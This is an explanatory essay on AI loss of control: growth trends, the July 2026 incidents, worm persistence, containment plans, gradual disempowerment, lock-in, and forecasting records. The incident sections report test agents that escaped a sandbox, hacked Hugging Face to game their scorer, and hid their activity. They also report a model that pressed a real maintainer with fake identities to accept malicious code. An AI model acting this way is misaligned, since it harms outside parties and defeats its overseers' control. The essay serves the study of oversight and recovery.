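In the growth equation, dI/dt = k·I^p, growth runs away if p is above 1. The time horizon is a rough stand-in for I. It doubled about every 5.3 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The next step depends on the true horizon of Opus 4.6, which METR could only place between 5 and 66 hours. For each possibility, one can find the p whose curve passes through all three models:

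| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling time since GPT-5 | p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 8.1 months | 0.8 |
| 12 hours | 3 months | 1.2 |
| 66 hours | 1.3 months | 1.4 |

With a p of 0.8, the horizon keeps growing but never becomes infinite. With 1.2, it becomes infinite around August 2027, though this date is about as reliable as the one for the world's population. With 1.4, it would have become infinite by May 2026, but METR measured 16 hours that month. The data therefore make the highest values unlikely but are compatible with values both above and below 1, even before allowing for errors in the other two measurements.

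With capability indexes, the estimate of p also depends on how the index relates to I. A straight line means that p is 0 if the index is I itself, but 1 if the index is the logarithm of I. DeepMind's index is compatible with a straight line, and so is Anthropic's on either side of its bend. A single bend between two straight lines may reflect a one-time rise in k, as would happen if a company adopted a better training method, rather than a higher p. If the index is logarithmic, only a slope that keeps rising would be good evidence of a runaway loop.

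With so few models, several trend shapes fit the data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has compared a straight line, a line with one break, a quadratic, a power law and an exponential, among others, on AI capabilities data. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart for Anthropic and found that the data also fit quite well with a one-time jump when the much larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. METR had argued against a jump with no change of slope, but not against this combination.

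A few more months of data would hardly help show whether progress is accelerating. Anthropic's index has recently been rising by about 29 points a year. Over the next three months, it would gain 7.3 points at that rate, or 7.9 if the rate doubles every year. That difference of 0.6 or 0.7 points is smaller than the gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points that dprkay found between internal and public models that appeared on the same date. After a full year, the predicted gains would be 29 and 42 points, which would be easy to tell apart. Even then, the index alone could not show whether the acceleration came from AI speeding up AI research, a run of good ideas or a larger supply of chips. Outsiders would also need to know how much research effort went in and how much of it came from AI, which are among the figures companies are least willing to publish.

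## Evidence on whether lost control can be regained

A loss of control is permanent only if the AI system keeps running or can restart, it resists or outlasts correction, and people lack either the means or the will to stop it. If any of these conditions fails, people can recover, though perhaps with enormous losses. Two incidents in July 2026 provide the best evidence so far of what happens when people try to stop a system that is acting outside its limits.

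### What ended the incidents of 2026

OpenAI was testing AI agents on difficult cybersecurity problems when some escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's request. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes their findings. About 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. The agents already had a way to produce the test answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into accepting those answers.

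Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, says that its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion earlier that week, after the agents had spent a weekend moving through its internal systems. Its staff removed the agents' access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its systems when the two companies began working together.

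OpenAI took much longer. One of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it found that its own agents were responsible.

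In an earlier clean-up, after an outage in early July, OpenAI's security team removed some exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the message board. By 8 July the agents had a new board and were back on the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders of that clean-up did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. In a second, more thorough response, OpenAI stopped the test runs and quarantined the main model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). Its account describes no attempt by the agents to prevent this.

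A few things did persist. On 19 July another model, in a separate test, found access material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator rights. The earlier agents had also downloaded private code from Hugging Face and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Unlike a stolen password, which a company can replace, published data can't be made secret again.

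The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident later that month, between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the run ended only because it reached its time limit.

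On 28 July AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* found unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. One agent had left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI removed this material with the help of GitHub, the site that hosts the project. It found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

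Anthropic later replayed the incident many times from the saved transcript. When researchers first edited the model's notes to warn that its actions could hurt real people, it attacked in 13% of replays, down from 83%. Once it had begun an attack, it stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% if it saw explicit evidence that the people were real. Three other models did better, attacking in between 0% and 13% of similar replays, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The model rarely stopped itself, but ending the run worked every time.

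It worked because the agents depended on computers that their developers or testers controlled. Timely detection was the weak point. In Scientific American, Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said of these and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". OpenAI believes that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had used this incident to improve that monitoring, so the figure is weaker evidence of how well the system would catch something new.

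Both incidents involved systems much weaker than the ones the hypothesis is about. In September, CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* still described superintelligence as hypothetical. The known incidents are also a biased sample, because unnoticed ones go unreported. Anthropic has tried to reduce this problem by searching its past transcripts. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, and the search found four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. This is reassuring about Anthropic's own tests, provided Claude is good at recognising such behaviour.

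### Programs that nobody ever removed

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, show how software can outlast attempts to remove it. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. It was stored only in working memory, so restarting a computer removed it, and the maker of the software it exploited had released a fix six months earlier. Yet security companies were still detecting it more than a decade later. Conficker infected millions of computers after it appeared in 2008. An alliance of companies and researchers blocked the web addresses it used to receive instructions, but about ten years later hundreds of thousands of machines were still infected.

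Removing nearly every copy may achieve little if the remaining copies can spread. If engineers clean 99% of a million infected machines and the number of copies then grows by 10% a week, it will reach a million again in about 48 weeks.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Slammer was 376 bytes long and could run on a neglected office computer. An advanced AI model takes up hundreds of gigabytes or more and needs expensive chips, whose owner would probably notice the higher electricity bill. This protection weakens as better software lets smaller machines do the same work. A worm also keeps using the weakness its author chose, whereas the agents in July kept looking for new ones. Fortune (2026) reports that most of their roughly 17,600 actions against Hugging Face failed, but they could replace a failed approach very quickly.

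The worms also survived largely because nobody cared enough to remove every copy. The remaining copies of Conficker do little damage, and people did not lose control of events because of them. An AI system could similarly persist on a forgotten server or a probe that can't be recalled, without people having lost anything they needed. Persistence leads to a permanent loss of control only if the surviving system can still prevail when people oppose it.

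### What a response could restore, and at what cost

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) reviewed preparations for a loss of control over AI. They found no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response, and warned that containment might fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone detected it. In 2026, the staff on call at OpenAI had to decide what an alert meant without knowing what another team had seen in May. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

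Responders also need to know who is attacking them. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, one group played senior US officials advising the president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying who was responsible emerged as a central need. After a real attack, Hugging Face said in its disclosure that it did not know which model had attacked it. When it tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters refused the material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Its staff instead used an open model on their own computers and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. Recovery may therefore depend on having an AI system that people can still trust, which would be harder if the most capable systems were the problem.

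*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the fullest plan for the stage after detection. It uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which now defines loss of control as a situation in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Where regaining control is still possible, responders would first contain the system by cutting it off from resources such as data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots. They would then have to remove the threat before restoring any of these. If a hostile system had left dormant copies on other devices, reconnecting the network too early would undo the containment. OpenAI's clean-up in early July failed in roughly this way, on a very small scale.

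The worst harm might come from the response to a loss of control. At the most extreme level of Gruetzemacher's plan, governments would shut down power grids and production, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. He therefore recommends preparing food supplies, medicines and backup power in advance, which would save lives and make leaders more willing to order a shutdown in time. He also argues that engineers could make recovery possible, though still damaging, in some cases where it would otherwise be impossible. They would do this by relying on physical barriers that no amount of intelligence can overcome, such as a power station that people can always turn off by hand.

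The distinction between difficult and impossible recovery seems sensible, but it would be of limited use during an emergency. Nobody would know which they faced until a recovery succeeded, and repeated failures would not prove that the next attempt would fail.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, looked at three drastic measures that a government might take against an AI system spread around the world:

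- **An electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear explosion high above the Earth can damage electronics over a huge area. In 1962 an American test over the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away.
- **A global internet shutdown.** The internet has no central switch. Tens of thousands of separately run networks make it up, and they can route traffic around a gap.
- **Specialised AI.** Simpler AI programs could hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power, if they did not themselves get out of hand.

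According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the study judged that none of these is reliable and that all could do terrible damage and might even provoke nuclear retaliation. The scenario is deliberately extreme, since it assumes the system has already spread everywhere. The finding is therefore a strong reason to act before that stage, but it does not apply to a system that still runs in a few known buildings.

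Vermeer was more optimistic about survival. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he wrote that a RAND team had looked for ways AI could cause human extinction and found that it would be very hard, though they could not rule it out. For example, a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive. To kill everyone, an AI system would need to have extinction as a goal, control the necessary physical systems, hide its actions or persuade people to help, and keep running without human workers.

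The study gives some reason to expect that people would have time to respond, but it does not address whether they could regain control once they had lost it. The 800,000 survivors might never regain any control. A system that had already taken control would not need to hurry, so the difficulty of killing everyone quickly would not protect them.

Some researchers hope to tell from a system's behaviour when loss of control is close to becoming irreversible. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has proposed five warning levels. IST's *Q&A* (2026) says that people can still change course at level 3, but that this ability may start to break down at level 4. Signs of level 4 include active concealment, real harm and a system that works against its safety mechanisms. In July, agents at both OpenAI and AISI concealed what they had done, but people stopped them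 soon after discovering what was happening. Such behaviour is a good reason for alarm, but whether people can recover depends at least as much on who controls the hardware.

Stopping a machine might also fail to restore the control people had lost. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. If a city's hospitals had handed all their scheduling and dispensing to AI and no longer employed anyone who knew how to do the work, the city could switch the AI off, but its hospitals would stop functioning. The city would regain control only as fast as people could relearn the work. Chin and colleagues point out that such losses don't require superintelligence, and that some have existed for a long time.

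### When people could stop but do not

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without any AI system rebelling. Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and states do so partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. People can therefore put pressure on them by striking, shopping elsewhere, protesting or refusing to fight. If AI did most of the work, companies and states would have less reason to respond to people's wishes. Each step towards this would look reasonable, because any company or country that refused to use AI would fall behind the others.

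The losses could also reinforce one another. Companies made rich by AI could lobby for laws that suited them, and a government that drew most of its revenue from those companies would have little reason to refuse. AI systems that wrote most of the news and entertainment might persuade people that nothing was wrong. In the end, according to the paper as quoted by Chin and colleagues, people would be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". By then they would also have lost the means by which earlier generations won rights from their rulers. This account explains in more detail how Alfour's soft point might come about.

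Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test, because their governments need little tax from citizens. Many of them are undemocratic, but Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it has remained one. Good institutions can evidently survive when citizens lose one source of influence over the government. However, Norway's government still needed its people as workers and soldiers, so the example doesn't show what would happen if citizens lost every source of influence at once.

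Stix and colleagues describe a similar build-up but expect it to end in a sudden failure. They think competition will probably lead society into a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough resources, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control. It would then take only a trigger, which could be a system with bad goals or an ordinary malfunction. Solving alignment would remove only the first of these, so they consider it highly unlikely that society would never face a threat.

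The argument resembles a calculation of how a small annual risk accumulates. If the chance of a trigger is 1% every year, the chance of at least one is 63% over a century and more than 99% over five centuries. But these figures depend on the risk staying the same. If people reduced it by a tenth every year, starting from 1%, the chance of a trigger ever occurring would be just under 10%. Stix and colleagues recommend measures that could lower the risk, including limits on what AI systems may do, monitoring, and emergency plans that are easy to carry out. People can also leave the state of vulnerability by withdrawing permissions, if they are willing to give up the benefits.

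It is uncertain whether AI companies would be willing to stop. In Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares them to players in a prisoner's dilemma. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said they want to stop, but only if everyone else does, because a company that stopped alone would lose its investors. One company head told Russell that governments would not step in until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

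The much smaller disaster at Hugging Face did have some effect. OpenAI paused part of its training and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, despite the cost. Anthropic had paused all its cybersecurity tests by the end of July, as Forkast reported, and two members of the US Congress, one from each party, were sponsoring an AI Kill Switch Act. These responses show that restraint is possible despite competition, though a few pauses at two companies fall short of stopping.

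Ordinary users have already resisted losing a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from its chatbot. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. People liked the model and OpenAI had a commercial reason to listen to them, but the model itself did nothing to bring about its return.

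OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Some of them objected again, but this time the company went ahead. Newer models could do the same things. The case shows that users' attachment can delay a shutdown by six months, but it provides little evidence about a system that runs a country's hospitals or armed forces and has no replacement.

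People have also reversed their dependence on other technologies. Oil companies began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s, and it became the normal fuel for cars almost everywhere. Governments phased it out, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for ordinary cars, stopped in 2021. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries almost entirely gave up the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Industry resisted both changes, and each required many governments to act.

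These examples show that dependence is not always permanent. Ending it can be slow, though, since about a century passed between the introduction of leaded petrol and its elimination. In both cases, companies could offer a substitute that did nearly the same job, so drivers kept their cars and households kept their refrigerators. The closest equivalent for AI would be to replace a dangerous system with a safer, perhaps less capable one. Giving up AI altogether would be more like giving up electricity, which no modern country has tried. Countries regulate electricity instead, and that has been enough because power stations do not pursue goals of their own, as AI systems might.

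### Goals that could outlast everyone

Under most forms of dependence, a later generation can still change its mind. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove that possibility and keep one set of goals in force for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Past rulers could not do this because they died, their successors wanted other things, and officials misunderstood or ignored their orders.

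An institution run by AI might avoid all of these problems. Its founders could store a detailed record of their goals, including a complete digital copy of a mind that understood those goals. When a new question came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of that mind, ask what it thought, and shut it down before its views could drift. Other AI systems with the same goals would carry out the decisions and watch for any system that deviated.

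Storing the record would be the easy part. Suppose it takes up a trillion bits, and the institution keeps 11 copies, compares them once a day and corrects each bit by majority vote. A vote fails only if at least six of the 11 copies of a bit go wrong on the same day. If each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong each day, the chance that any vote fails in a billion years is about one in six billion. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a war, a design flaw or a saboteur could damage every copy at once.

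The argument therefore needs several larger assumptions. AI has to be able to do all the work of running and defending the institution, so that the institution never depends on people who might rebel. Somebody has to know how to build AI systems that reliably keep the goals they start with. The institution also has to be too powerful for any rival to overthrow. It could become that powerful if one country or company won a decisive lead, or if the leading powers agreed to set it up. Finally, nothing from outside, such as an alien civilisation, can be strong enough to interfere.

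The assumption about reliable goals implies that people have already solved much of the problem that makes them fear losing control of AI. In that case, the small group that chose the goals would keep control, and everyone else would lose it. An AI system that had escaped its makers could also try to lock in its own goals, but it would have to solve the same problem for its successors. If it failed, its goals might drift, although that would not necessarily return people to power.

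Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in would be feasible, but this doesn't mean anyone would choose it. The founders might prefer an institution that could learn, and they could use the same technology to protect elections or free debate for a very long time. Unrivalled power is probably the greatest uncertainty, because no government has ever had it over the whole world. Until some institution does, its rivals, and perhaps its own citizens, could still prevent lock-in, even if the technology already existed.

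## Surveys, forecasts and where scenarios part from them

Nobody alive today will be able to check whether one set of goals stays in force for a million years. Many other claims about advanced AI concern the next few years or decades, and some are precise enough to score because they give a defined event, a date and a probability. Before the date arrives, people can check how accurate the forecaster's earlier forecasts were, and whether the probability rests on a base rate (how often similar things have happened) or on a model that others can examine.

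Many public statements about AI don't define the event they predict. Anthropic, for example, predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines that phrase more precisely, so that people can eventually judge the prediction, and gives it around a 6% chance of coming true. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes the same vagueness in older long-range forecasts. Even a precise forecast can be impossible to check decades later if nobody still collects reliable figures on its subject. The 1960 formula for the world's population gave an exact date but no probability, so it could only be right or wrong.

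### A forecast that missed badly

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on short-range questions. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the tournament's superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and its experts 8.6%.

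The Brier score measures how bad such a miss is. For a yes-or-no event it is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The superforecasters scored (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and the experts 0.84, so both would have done much better by tossing a coin.

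Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose someone believes an event is 10% likely. If they report 10%, their expected squared error is 0.09, but if they round down to 0%, it rises to 0.10.

A single miss proves little, because events to which a perfectly reliable forecaster gives a 2.3% chance should still happen about once in 43 times. But the participants also underestimated AI on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four outcomes, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. The superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen if the outcomes were independent, but faster AI progress made each one more likely. The superforecasters therefore probably made one large mistake about the pace of AI rather than four separate ones.

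Participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on these, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the program.

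Participants in the tournament also estimated the risk of catastrophes by 2100, and experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. Participants' accuracy on questions with known answers had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so comparing the two sides' scores can't settle the dispute.

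In a smaller project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. The answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Most of the disagreement will therefore probably remain in 2030 whatever happens before then, and if the catastrophe does occur, there may be nobody alive to check the forecasts.

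### The record over decades

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The predictions most often put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts', a finding that many people still repeat.

That second finding rests on a spreadsheet error, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. The data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction was based on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Several people, including Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

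The clustering of dates mostly remains in Armstrong's corrected analysis, where 36% of all predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% among researchers working on human-level AI and 27% among other AI researchers. If people always place AI about 20 years away, their dates are probably weak evidence of when it will arrive, but this doesn't show that AI is still 20 years away. The sample also overrepresents people who wanted to publish a date, and someone who expected nothing for a century had less reason to do so.

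In 1993, Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, but few people would have bet that it would. The later limit is still four years away. Vinge gave no probability, so any score depends on what "surprise" means. If it means a 10% chance that the event falls outside the range, his Brier score (lower is better) will be 0.01 if superhuman intelligence arrives by the end of 2030 and 0.81 if it does not.

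People would also need to agree on whether it has arrived. AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but it does not yet far exceed the best people in nearly every intellectual task. The same essay also predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Telling the Future, a newsletter about forecasting, notes that this deadline has passed. That version of the prediction almost certainly failed, because in 2023 the best public models could complete software tasks of only a few minutes.

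Studies of long-range forecasts are scarce because researchers must wait so long for results. The best evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected forecasts about world politics in 1988 and 1997 and could score the longest ones 25 years later. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues analysed forecasts about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change.

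They used AUC, the chance that a forecaster had given a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, an article about the same forecasts, reports AUCs of 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists on nuclear weapons 25 years ahead. Border changes were harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.86 even on the five-year forecasts, which were the easiest. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* notes that expertise gave no advantage on borders.

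These results show that some things can be forecast 25 years ahead, but they give much less support to long-range forecasts of superintelligence. Few countries ever build nuclear weapons, and those that do usually spend many years on it, so forecasters had a base rate and visible signs to use. Nobody has a base rate for machines surpassing people. AUC also measures only ranking, so a forecaster who gave 2% to every event that happened and 1% to every event that did not would get a perfect score, even though the probabilities would be far too low.

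Even one-year forecasts about AI often fail. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The predictions didn't include probabilities, so this record can't show whether the forecasters were overconfident or deliberately chose bold predictions.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% of those they contacted replied, giving 2,778 responses. One group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another group estimated when machines could take over every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

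A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap must come mostly from the wording. The answers also change quickly. A similar survey in 2022 put the date for all tasks at 2060, while the 2023 survey put it at 2047.

Two other questions come close to the claim that people could lose control permanently. One asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5%. The other asked for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. The second event is a narrower case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different groups answered the two questions, and the result resembles the experiment on the Soviet Union in which professional forecasters judged a more detailed story more probable. The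 answers show that many researchers take the danger seriously, but they don't establish whether its probability is closer to 5% or 10%. Only 15% of the researchers contacted responded, and the rest might have answered differently.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel, LEAP, that repeatedly asks experts, superforecasters and the public about AI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey wave from April and May. That survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that can outperform nine in ten professionals at 90% or more of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

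The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only 40% (an 80% chance that it happens before 2100, multiplied by a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it does), so a headline saying that they expect it by 2050 would be misleading. Their other answers imply that the overall probability reaches 50% around 2057.

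The question is also about what panellists will agree on, which isn't quite the same as what machines will be able to do. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* note that the institute had to correct its first report because it misdescribed another question of this type.

LEAP's shorter-term forecasts have again been too slow. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time. On 8 May, before the survey had closed and with more than seven months of the year left, METR reported 3.1 hours. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize mathematics problems. AI solved one about a year later.

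A wave from May and June 2026 dealt with harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050. Panellists also estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people died within five years:

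| Median expert's probability | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These questions are much easier to score than questions about the fate of humanity. But they measure deaths, so they would miss a world in which everyone survived but nobody could change anything, and would count a terrible accident from which society recovered.

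Small details of a question's wording can also decide how a forecast resolves. Experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

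*The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting*, an essay on the 2022 tournament, compares the tournament's long-range answers to opinion polls because too many things could change before the forecast date. The comparison seems too strong in general, since forecasters can estimate an outcome without listing every path to it, as Tetlock's forecasters did. It is fairer for the estimates of AI catastrophe, which are based on neither a base rate nor a track record.

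### AI 2027, a story built on forecasts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) combines a scenario with forecasts. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to automate coding and then AI research. During 2027, its systems go from doing most of a research engineer's work to outperforming people at everything. The scenario has two endings. In one, AI eventually kills everyone to make room for solar panels and data centres, and in the other, people slow AI development.

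AI 2027 is based on extrapolated trends, about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In 2025 its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were later. Both can be true if, for example, 2027 had a 15% chance, more than any other year, but most of the probability fell after it. They also thought the final stage could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower than in the story, taking from about ten weeks to five years.

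Their group, the AI Futures Project, has compared the story with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and in an August 2026 update:

| Statement in the story | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
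| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October |
| Rivals are 3 to 9 months behind the leader in late 2025 | The top American rivals were up to 2 months behind |
| China's best models are about 6 months behind in mid-2026 | They were about 7 months behind |
| China starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 | The group had seen no sign of this by August |

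In the story, AI speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026 and 1.9 by the end of the year. In its October study of Anthropic, METR tentatively attributed 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress to AI, which would be a speed-up by a factor of about 1.8. That is close to the story's figures, but METR measured overall progress at one company, and its estimate of the doubling was very uncertain.

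One danger arrived earlier than in the story. In the January 2027 chapter, OpenBrain's safety team finds that a new model might be able to hack into other computers, copy itself and avoid detection. OpenAI's agents did some of this when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, though to cheat on a test rather than to survive. The story's claims for late 2026, including a 30% rise in the stock market and a 10,000-person protest in Washington, will be easy to check in January.

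In February the AI Futures Project estimated that reality was moving at about 65% of the story's pace, and in August at 70% to 90%. The group chose the measures and graded itself. It has been open about its errors, including a wrongly drawn curve of how long a software task AI could complete. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as its model implied, but 0.66 times as fast as the curve it published. A larger problem is that a single figure for speed makes sense only if the world is on the same path as the story, so it can't represent China doing something else entirely.

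The group's expected dates have moved in both directions. It now forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its dates moved later during 2025, and in January 2026 the Croatian newspaper Večernji list, citing The Guardian, reported that superintelligence was now expected around 2034. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) then moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Some of the change came from new data, but Kokotajlo also shortened the tasks he thought an automated coder would have to manage, from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him.

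The August update includes a simple model that shows how much these dates depend on guesses. If AI makes software engineers u times as fast, the gain is u − 1. Kokotajlo's central estimates are that u is now 2, that the gain doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a u of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the automated coder around May 2028. But Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value of u today. Starting there would require almost nine doublings and move the date to about spring 2030.

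The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slowed it, the dates could pass without the forecasts being wrong. The assumption may make the forecasts more informative about the technology, but it makes them harder to score.

Večernji list quotes two critics of the story. Gary Marcus called it fiction and its conclusions science-fiction nonsense. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said that AI's abilities are too uneven and that society changes more slowly than the story assumes. Forecasters at FutureSearch, who had worked with the same models in 2025, expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later they found many of the story's specific predictions "scarily close" to reality.

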